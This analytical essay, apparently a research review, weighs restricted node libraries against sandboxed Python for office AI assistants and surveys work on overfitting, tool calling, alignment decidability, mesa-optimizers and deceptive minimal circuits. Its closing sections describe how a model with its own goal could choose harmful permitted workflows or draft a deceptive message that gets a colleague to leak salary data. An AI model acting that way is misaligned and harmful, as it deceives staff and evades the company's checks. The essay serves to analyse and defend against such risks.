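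Both models are long out of date, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes. Anka also allows unbounded loops and web requests, so the experiment is better evidence about a tidier way of writing programs than about limiting what they can do.

Models have seen few examples of small languages, a disadvantage that Anka's guide may have hidden. Joel, Wu and Fard (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation*, reviewed 111 papers and attributed models' poor results in such languages to scarce training data. The problem persists in some recent models. *DSL-Bench* gave seven models tasks in 18 specialised languages without any worked examples. On average, 31 per cent of the programs had valid syntax and only 12 per cent did the task. The choice of language accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in correct answers, and the choice of model for 8 per cent. The benchmark left out the leading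 closed models, and some of its languages, such as Lean for mathematical proofs, are hard for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Even so, a designer who invents a language should plan to provide a guide and plenty of examples.

### Fitting the examples by accident

A small language also helps synthesisers that learn from examples avoid overfitting, which means producing a program that matches the examples but not the user's intent. Suppose a user wants to double a number and gives one example, in which 2 becomes 4. If the language has only x and addition, x + x is the only function that fits. If it also has multiplication, x × x fits too, but it turns 3 into 9 instead of 6.

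Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019), in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, proved that enlarging a grammar never reduces the number of wrong programs that fit a given set of examples. The larger grammar still contains every wrong program that fitted before, and it may add more. They also ran five synthesisers on 180 problems with six grammars. Each problem asked for a loop invariant, a condition that stays true on every pass of a loop and helps to prove a program correct. Every synthesiser failed on some problems that it had solved with a smaller grammar. For instance, when Padhi and colleagues added multiplication by a constant, the tool CVC4 failed on 21 such problems.

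They looked more closely at LoopInvGen, which uses counterexample-guided synthesis and so starts another round each time a checker rejects its proposed condition. The table below shows its results on one problem, with each row adding to the building blocks allowed in the rows above it.

| What the grammar adds | Rounds needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for equality | No solution | – |
| Comparisons such as x < y | 19 | 0.32 seconds |
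| Addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 seconds |
| Multiplication by a constant | 57 | 2.48 seconds |
| Multiplication of two variables | 76 | 55.3 seconds |
| Other integer arithmetic | 88 | 68.0 seconds |

The weakest grammar was too small to solve the problem, but features beyond comparisons were unnecessary and most of them slowed LoopInvGen down. When successful runs were compared across all the problems, a more expressive grammar made the tool slower in 65 per cent of cases. In two thirds of those slower cases the number of rounds stayed the same, which suggests that the larger search was the main cause. In 27 per cent of them the number of rounds rose, which points to overfitting.

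The checker rejected every wrong candidate, so overfitting only slowed synthesis. Someone who gives FlashFill two examples has no such checker and might accept the wrong program. These results apply less directly to language models, which usually get a written request as well as examples. A request to "double" a number, for instance, rules out x × x.

Padhi and colleagues' simple remedy was to run the tool on several grammars at once and take the first correct answer. An office assistant could similarly try the eight ordinary nodes before turning to a larger library. This is safe only if the company would accept any workflow from the larger library.

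### Free code and fixed calls

Most evidence that restriction hurts comes from AI agents. An agent usually calls one tool at a time in a fixed format and reads each result before deciding what to do next. It can instead write a script that combines calls to the same tools with loops and arithmetic. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) compared the two methods on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools. The last column gives the results for scripting agents that did not get a description of what each tool returns.

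| Model | Fixed calls | Scripts | Scripts without those descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Scripts also used 70 to 90 per cent fewer tokens, because intermediate results did not have to pass through the model. Gemma's small gain could be due to chance, and the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates. In the last column, where the models had to guess the form of each result, two of the three did worse with scripts than with fixed calls. An assistant that uses a node library should therefore see every node's output type.

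In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared scripts with fixed calls on 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. Scripts matched or beat fixed calls for 11 of them. The average was slightly lower with scripts, 77.0 per cent against 78.6, because three OpenAI models lost 20 to 27 points by writing line breaks incorrectly. The tools only repeated back the values they received, so the test measured whether models made the right calls, not whether they finished a job.

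Fixed calls did badly when a task needed many calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 made every call when a task needed 70, but never made all of them when a task needed 100. With scripts, it made all 100. A for-each node would remove this limit without allowing arbitrary code.

Removing some of a coding agent's tools has little effect on its pass rate if the remaining ones can do the same work. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with three different sets of tools. Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points, although the effect of using a single code-running tool on cost ranged from a 25 per cent saving to a 14 per cent increase. All three sets let the agents run arbitrary code, so no agent lost any ability.

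Like a script, a node workflow passes results directly from one step to the next, so the model does not have to copy them. But it cannot compute anything that no node provides. If most of the benefit of scripts comes from combining calls, a restricted library can keep much of it, though none of these studies tested that directly.

### Reasoning in a strict format

The model also has to write its workflow in a particular format, and research from 2024 suggested that strict formats made models reason worse. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, traced most of this loss to asking for a format rather than to masking. Open-weight models averaged 61.5 per cent when they answered freely, 57.3 per cent when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON, and 55.7 per cent when masking also enforced it.

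Three of the four closed models tested lost little or nothing when the prompt only asked for a format. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics problems when masking forced it to use XML, a format with labelled tags, because it filled the answer with placeholders instead of doing the calculation.

Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer in a separate step recovered most of the loss, improving accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsening it in two. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also reports that structured reasoning can be harmless for strong models and very harmful for weak ones. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to code synthesis, where the format is part of the task, but letting a model think before it writes a workflow is easy to try.

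Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *Constrained Decoding* that masking matched or beat free generation when the prompt and required format stayed the same. They explain this with a proof that removing wrong answers and scaling up the probabilities of the rest never lowers the right answer's probability if the grammar permits that answer. If the grammar excludes it, its probability drops to zero.

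That condition is the same as coverage. In one of their tests, models had to join the last letters of four names, and the mask allowed only four-letter answers, so it never excluded the right one. An office library doesn't guarantee coverage, because a request may need a node that the library lacks.

### Small languages or Python in a sandbox

*DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (Joshi, 2026) argues that LLMs are more reliable when they write in small languages. A small language has fewer ways to say the same thing, so a few examples are enough to teach it to a model. If the model makes a mistake, an automatic checker can explain the error in terms of the task. Joshi's example tests what happens when the clocks of two servers disagree. In ordinary Java, the scenario is hard to see among dozens of incidental decisions, such as how to encode text. In Joshi's language, the program lists the servers,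 their clocks and what each user does, so a reviewer can read it as a description of the experiment.

Joshi acknowledges that the benefits depend on keeping the language small and that designing and maintaining it takes work. *LLMs Need a Smaller Executable World*, written in reply, adds that Joshi did not compare models' success in the small language with that in plain Java or JSON. It also warns that a language can be too narrow to express legitimate requests.

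The alternative is to let the model write ordinary Python in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks. Models already know Python, nobody has to design a language, and a script can perform almost any calculation a user asks for. Results from Rai and from Patel and colleagues suggest that many current models handle scripts well. The best direct evidence for a small language comes from Anka's ten tasks, which were run on old models. On reliability alone, Python looks like the better default for a strong model.

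Safety changes the comparison. A sandbox controls what a script can reach, but a script that may both read salaries and send messages can combine the two in too many ways to check easily. For routine work such as invoice reminders, a small library covers most requests and is much easier to check. An analyst with a new question every day needs something closer to Python. The company could give that analyst a sandbox that holds a copy of the data without salaries and blocks anything from being sent out.

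### Work that goes elsewhere

If the library can't do a job, staff may find a less safe way to do it. They might paste a table into a public chatbot, or persuade an administrator to add an escape node such as RunCode for exceptional cases. Such a node can allow a very broad range of actions, as shell commands do in GitHub workflows. Staff may also use it for jobs that don't need it, as happened with the free-text database queries described earlier.

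There is little data on how often people switch tools because of restrictions, but a hypothetical example shows why it matters. Suppose a company's staff make 1,000 requests a month. A restricted assistant handles 700 and never leaks private data, while the other 300 go to an unrestricted tool that leaks it once in every 1,000 requests. The company can expect 0.3 leaks a month. If staff then move another 400 requests to the unrestricted tool because using one tool is simpler, the figure rises to 0.7, even though the restricted assistant still leaks nothing.

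Now suppose a broader library could handle 900 requests but leaked once in every 10,000 requests. The company could expect 0.09 leaks a month from the library and 0.1 from the 100 requests that still went elsewhere, or 0.19 in total. The broader library would be safer for the company as a whole.

To notice this, a company has to track what share of its automated work runs under the restriction. It can count the workflows that use an escape node, log every refusal, and ask some of the people who were refused what they did next. They lost time if they did the work by hand, and if they pasted the salary table into another tool, the company also lost some of the safety the restriction was meant to provide. The company can use the most frequent refusals to decide which narrow node to build next.

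## Whether a restricted library can keep out programs with the wrong goals

The guarantees so far have covered particular acts, such as changing a stored table or emailing a salary. Some researchers hope to go further, with a set of building blocks that nobody could assemble into a system that works against its users.

### Building from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) set out this hope in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, and later published an expanded journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). Their argument runs as follows:

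1. A judge is a program that receives a model's input and output and either approves or rejects the output. A model is aligned if the judge approves its output for every possible input.
2. No program can decide this for every model. If someone claimed to have such a verifier, an adversary could write a model that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. It gives a bad output if the verdict is "aligned" and only good ones if the verdict is "misaligned". The result is an application of Rice's theorem.
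3. The theorem concerns arbitrary models. A designer can instead start with a finite set of models and operations that have the property and preserve it. Everything built from them is then aligned, however large it grows.
4. Every system should also halt. An ordinary neural network does, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. If its input has L binary digits, someone could in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and show each output to the judge.
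5. Since 2^L is usually far too many, the designer can run the judge on each output as it appears. If the judge rejects one, a filter replaces it with a dummy output that the judge approves.

A message of 100 characters, at eight bits each, has 2^800 possible versions, or about 10^241, so the exhaustive check in step 4 matters only in theory. The filter is practical and works on any model that halts. In the office, it could hold each message, run the judge, and send nothing if the judge rejected it. This assumes an acceptable dummy always exists, which may be false if, say, a payment is due today and doing nothing incurs a penalty.

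Halting makes alignment checkable, but Melo and colleagues state that it does not make a system aligned. They also point out that a designer could use the same procedure to build a model that provably misbehaves. They say the hardest part in practice is writing the judge.

Their 2024 version states too broadly that once halting is decidable for a class of systems, the systems' other properties are decidable as well. That is true only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If inputs can have any length, the version of Rice's theorem for programs that always halt still applies, so other properties can be undecidable.

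With finitely many inputs, the adversary from step 2 doesn't rule out an exhaustive verifier. The verifier would run the adversary on every input, and the adversary would begin by running the verifier, so neither would ever finish. Because the adversary doesn't halt, it isn't one of the permitted systems.

An agent may run forever even if each of its steps halts, so Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces it into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They would allow only about 2^5 = 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine each one. The counter ensures that the agent halts, but a judge that checks one message at a time will still approve twenty harmless-looking yes-or-no answers that together reveal a salary.

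### Whether alignment is compositional

Step 3 requires operations that preserve alignment when connected. Halting is preserved in sequence, since two steps that each finish will also finish when run one after the other. But a judge's approval of each step generally doesn't carry over to the sequence.

Suppose the judge approves a price update if the new price is within 10 per cent of the old one. A node that raises prices by 10 per cent passes for every input. Two of these nodes in a row turn 100 into 110 and then 121, a rise of 21 per cent, which the judge would reject. A filter after the second node would catch this because it compares 121 with 100. But then the guarantee comes from the filter, and it would also hold for nodes that nobody had proved anything about, provided they halted.

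*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) uses the term "compositional safety failure" for cases where components that each passed validation interact to produce unsafe behaviour. Spera concludes that validating parts separately and then combining them never gives a formal guarantee that the whole is safe. This is right about leaks and probably about alignment in general, but it is too strong for properties such as "changes no stored table", which a node-by-node proof does establish.

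Alignment also depends on what the user wants, which is not part of the program. A workflow that mails the overdue total to the finance manager is correct if the user asked for it and wrong if the user wanted the total kept private until Monday. No fact about Filter or Sum distinguishes the two cases. The judge could take the request as input, but then it would have to work out what the user meant, which is most of the original problem.

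Even a perfect judge of this type could not enforce noninterference, because it checks only one run at a time. For example, it would approve the greeting workflow, whose "hello" reveals that someone has a high salary.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies to Melo and colleagues. The paper accepts that a checker can examine one fixed, finite system, though this may take impossibly long. It argues that this doesn't help with artificial general intelligence, which it takes to be a system that can compute anything computable and rewrite itself without restriction.

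For finite machines, the argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. It implies that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita reads each structure as a possible configuration of hardware and surroundings. A system that keeps changing may end up in any of these configurations, so checking the current one is not enough.

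An update rule takes a program and returns its next version. The paper also proves that, for a broad class of update rules, no algorithm can always tell whether an update leaves a program's safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "the update preserves safety" rather than to safety itself.

The paper concludes from this that no algorithm can predict whether the next version will be safe, even given that the current one is. That does not follow, and the paper's own example refutes it. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the update rule always produces a program that answers no input except possibly 0. Every updated program is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" will be right.

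A weaker conclusion does hold, namely that for some update rules no algorithm can always predict whether a safe program will stay safe. Suppose a program is safe if it never emails the salary table on a weekday, and the update makes it do on weekdays whatever it previously did at weekends. Knowing that the current version is safe doesn't show what it does at weekends, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can always check this.

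The paper's conclusions depend on premises that a node library can avoid:

| Premise | What it supports | How a library avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Programs can compute anything computable | No algorithm can check every program | Leave out unbounded loops and code nodes, and limit the size of data |
| The system can turn itself into any program | No algorithm can always predict whether safety survives | Require every new version to use the same library |
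| One method must settle every safety question in every finite configuration | Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies | Prove one chosen property for one chosen library |

The second row matters most. A workflow that rewrites itself using only the eight ordinary nodes still cannot change a stored table, however many versions it goes through. Gumbau Mezquita similarly concedes that the theorem about updates may not apply if a designer allows only a small, fixed set of changes. However, this restriction makes the system less able to improve itself.

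The paper also proves that an evolving system can fool any checker that looks at a program's behaviour on finitely many inputs, by misbehaving only on the others. This result is a good reason to distrust testing, but it doesn't affect a checker that reads the program's text and relies on a proof about its nodes, such as the even-number proof.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses theorems by Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in ways nobody can predict. This argument, too, depends on the system being sufficiently expressive. Neither paper shows that a restricted system is unsafe or offers a way to make an unrestricted one provably safe.

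### Programs that search for their own ends

A program can have the wrong goal only if it has a goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

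Training a neural network also searches through possible settings of the network for one that scores well on the training objective. The result may itself be an optimizer, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer. Its objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and it will score the same either way. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, an agent that seeks red things will navigate skilfully to the wrong objects.

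A toy model in the paper explains why training might produce a searching program at all. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the number of candidates left. Giving the program the ability to do x bits of searching on each case costs f(x) of them. The rest go into ready-made rules, spread over N kinds of case that each need different rules. Each case then benefits from (P − f(x)) ÷ N + x bits. With the invented values P = 1,000 and f(x) = x², the best choice of x is N ÷ 2:

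| Kinds of case (N) | Bits per case from ready-made rules | Bits per case from searching |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 97.5 | 5 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 25 |

The more varied the work, the more useful it is to let the program search. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable simplifications, such as assuming that f does not depend on how varied the work is. A commenter on the forum version called that assumption blatantly false. The model still suggests building many narrow systems instead of one general one, a simple precaution that the paper also discusses.

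The forum version, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, names another influence, "algorithmic range", which is the extent of the set of algorithms that training can find. A wider range is more likely to include a mesa-optimizer that training can reach. A table that stores a separate answer for every input is at one extreme and can never be a mesa-optimizer. When a reader asked how the term differed from existing ones, one of the authors replied that it was basically the same as model capacity, and the paper now uses that name.

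The node library directly determines which algorithms a synthesised program can use, which is the best theoretical reason to hope that a small library keeps out unwanted goals. But limits on program size can have the opposite effect. Directions through one long maze take longer to write down than a general method for solving mazes, so Hubinger and colleagues expect pressure for short programs to favour search. A limit of ten nodes per workflow might therefore encourage a compact search where a longer workflow would have used plain rules.

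### The smallest circuit for a task

Penalising slow programs looked more promising than penalising long ones. In *Open question* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano posed the problem in terms of Boolean circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates with no cycles, so each gate works only once. He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", his term for a system that solves the problem only because doing so currently serves some other goal. A daemon that makes predictions might be accurate while accuracy keeps it in use, and later issue "predictions" that help it at the user's expense.

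Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task would not contain a daemon. If part of a circuit computes whether to predict well and gets "yes", a smaller circuit can skip that computation and have the "yes" built in, so it can't later switch to predicting badly. He saw two obstacles to proving this. Nobody had a precise definition of a daemon, and a daemon's parts might be so tangled together that no efficient procedure could extract the smaller circuit, even if one existed.

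For some tasks, it is trivially impossible to keep out programs with the wrong goals. Suppose the task is to take the text of any program and list its first million steps. Even the smallest circuit that does this has to run whatever program it receives, including one with the wrong goals. A useful version of the question has to exclude tasks like this, but it is hard to say exactly which tasks those are.

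Evan Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the problem also arises in more natural tasks:

1. Some tasks come with their own training data, such as "classify this image using these labelled examples". For a large enough collection of them, the smallest circuit will probably learn from the examples, because a table of ready answers grows with every new task.
2. To learn, the circuit searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does well on the examples, and then runs it.
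3. Suppose that for at least one task in the collection, the policy it finds is deceptive.
4. Combine the collection into a single task that begins by picking one of the originals at random. The same circuit is the smallest one for the combined task, and it sometimes runs a deceptive policy.

The circuit as a whole must be small, but nothing requires it to search for small policies. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee".

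One critic asked why the smallest circuit would learn a policy when it could have the right one built in. People use machine learning because they can't write a good image classifier by hand, but the smallest circuit is by definition the best one that exists, whether or not anyone could find it. Hubinger answered that with enough tasks, building in the answers would take a larger circuit than learning them. For example, a method that follows the slope downhill is hard to beat for finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve. The critic agreed that a giant table of answers would be too large, but still expected a collection of very good shortcuts to be smaller than a circuit that learns.

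Another reply noted that the proof doesn't depend on what "deceptive" means. The same steps work for any property and don't require the circuit to search. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a collection of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then some single task has a smallest circuit that misbehaves. The case that this condition is ever met rests on an account of learning that is plausible but unproven. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than the post suggested, and said the details about search were there to make its assumptions believable.

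### A search without loops

Whatever the smallest circuit does, a circuit that is merely free of loops can certainly search. Anyone can write out a finite search in full, with a separate piece of the program for each candidate. The office library doesn't even need that much space. Suppose a user wants the shortest route for a driver who has to visit five customers:

1. ReadTable loads the five customers, with a column that holds the same value in every row.
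2. Four Joins on that column combine the table with itself, which gives 5^5 = 3,125 rows. Each row is a list of five stops.
3. Filter keeps the 120 rows in which no customer appears twice.
4. More Joins look up the distance between each stop and the next, and Formula adds the distances.
5. Sort puts the shortest route first.

This workflow has no loop, uses only ordinary nodes and always halts. It also meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, since it searches through possible plans and the Formula node holds the objective. If that node added up the fees a driver could claim instead of the distances, the workflow would have a different objective but would still pass every check on nodes, types and private marks.

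Removing Sort would not help, because Filter could still select every route shorter than 20 kilometres. To exclude search altogether, a designer would have to stop workflows from building combinations or from comparing them, and most office work needs both. A step budget limits search more directly than a ban on loops does. With ten customers, the same method would create 10^10 rows and exhaust a budget of ten million steps almost at once.

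Melo and colleagues use certain networks as examples of systems that always halt, and these networks are loop-free in the same sense. Always halting does not prevent such a network from comparing a fixed number of plans before it produces an output.

### AI written as readable code

If a restriction can't exclude unwanted objectives, people may still be able to find them by reading the program's code. In 2024 Segerie and Gédéon proposed "constructability", in which language models would build AI systems as ordinary code instead of training them as neural networks. Each change would be submitted as a pull request, a proposed edit that reviewers can read and test before accepting. They argue that if a system started to pursue something unintended, reviewers could see it in the part of the code that defines the system's aims.

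Segerie and Gédéon draw encouragement from Stockfish, a chess program that was superhuman before it used neural networks. Over ten versions, its rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528 while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft, is a closer model for their proposal. It writes functions and adds them to a library of skills as it plays. Segerie and Gédéon would have people review the whole library before the agent runs and remove skills such as "Combat humans", which would make it a restricted node library with skills as the nodes.

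Segerie and Gédéon's prototype recognised one type of flower in photographs. It combined very small neural networks for petals, centres, leaves and stems, and reached 76 per cent accuracy on a test where guessing would score 50. An ordinary network of similar size reached 92 per cent. They could swap the petal detector for a separately trained one with no noticeable loss of performance, which supports the idea that reviewers could examine and replace parts one at a time. But they had to sort the training images by hand because language models did it too unreliably, and a flower detector is very different from an agent with goals. They call their case for safety weaker than their case for feasibility.

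The main difficulty is that readable code can still deceive its readers. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write code that looked innocent but did something malicious. A good entry could pass for an honest mistake, so a reviewer would have to catch every bug to be sure of catching such code.

Strict style rules would make the job easier. For instance, the rules for C programs at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory forbid recursion and require every loop to have a limit that a checking tool can confirm, except for one marked loop that waits for requests. Such rules prevent many hiding places, but the route workflow would satisfy them whichever column its Formula added up, so a reviewer would still have to know what the column meant.

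Segerie and Gédéon also assume, as a working hypothesis, that "deep deception" is not a serious concern. They say the only way they know to prevent it in a general superhuman system is formal proof inside giant simulations. The model that writes the code would itself be a neural network whose safety nobody can guarantee, so they would confine it to a laboratory and release only the code, after an audit.

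### The model that writes the programs

A node library has the same limitation. It restricts the range of algorithms the workflows can implement, but the range of the language model that writes them depends on that model's own architecture and training. If the model has a goal of its own, removing RunCode does not eliminate it.

Such a model can choose a harmful workflow from the permitted ones. It could send payment reminders to customers who have already paid, or rank suppliers by a column that favours one of them. Both workflows use the nodes as the designer intended. To catch them, someone has to compare the workflow with the request, but a user who asked for "the best supplier" may not notice which column the model used.

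The more alarming route is through the text of a message. Suppose the model writes a workflow with two nodes. DraftMessage contains "Payroll moves to a new system tonight. Please upload the salary file to the address below", and SendMessage delivers it to a colleague in payroll. The workflow never reads the salary table, so nothing in it is marked private, and the recipient is in the company directory. A colleague who believes the message will upload the file, leaking data that no workflow could leak directly.

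Free text also allows far more possible outputs than the nodes do. The eight ordinary nodes allow 32,768 sequences of five, while 200 characters of plain letters and spaces allow about 10^286 messages. A designer can reduce the number of possible messages by letting the model pick from reviewed templates and fill the gaps only with numbers and names from tables. The assistant could then no longer write an apology to a customer or explain an unusual invoice, so the company would probably keep a free-text node for some jobs. A person should read those messages before they go out, knowing that a model wrote them and that the library doesn't limit the requests they can contain.
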